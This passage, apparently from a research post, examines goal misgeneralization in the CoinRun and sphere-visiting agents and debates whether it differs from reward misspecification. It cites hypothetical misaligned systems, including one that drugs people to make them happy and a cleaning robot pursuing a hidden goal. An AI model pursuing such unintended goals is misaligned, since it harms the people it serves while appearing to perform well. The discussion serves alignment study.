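The CoinRun agent is more like the system that never cared about happiness, since there is little sign that a representation of the coin ever guided it. The sphere-visiting agent may be closer to the system with the wrong concept, if it has a concept of the correct order for visiting the spheres but equates it with whatever order its partner demonstrates.

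In the comments under the post, Steven Byrnes replies that "generalization" is a neutral term for how an agent trained in some situations acts in others, and that "mis" means the result is wrong by the programmer's standard, not the agent's. Another commenter objects that "misgeneralization" still suggests there is one naturally correct way to generalize. One of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiments disputes the example of the system that drugs people. The researcher argues that if training rewarded the system for making people happy, and it still does so in an unintended way, it is doing well by its reward and the problem is reward misspecification.

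A further reply is that only the behavioural goal misgeneralizes, the goal people use to model what the agent does. This is a good defence of the term "goal misgeneralization", but it limits what we can infer from it, because the CoinRun agent can then be an example without trying to do anything in the representational or search sense. Soares's distinction also remains useful to anyone who wants to fix an agent, because they need to know which of the two problems it has.

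### Is behaviour all that matters for agents this simple?

Perhaps only behaviour is worth classifying in agents as simple as these. If we knew what the CoinRun agent would do in every level, we would know whether to use it, and saying that it "wants" to go right would add little. This is a good reason not to spend much time on whether it has desires.

Nobody has observed these agents in every possible level, and claims about their goals and beliefs can help predict what they would do in new ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It may clean just as well as a robot that wants a clean room. If both robots learned what really happens to the dirt, the one that wants less stuff would stop cleaning. A dispositional definition could include this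 difference in behaviour, but someone would have to think of testing for it, and considering what the robot might want and believe is one way to come up with the test.

The description "it goes right" already predicts most of what researchers have seen the CoinRun agent do. Distinguishing what an agent believes from what it wants is more useful for the sphere-visiting agent. If that agent follows its partner because it trusts it, it might stop once training taught it that partners can be wrong, but if it simply wants to follow, training might have to change its goal.
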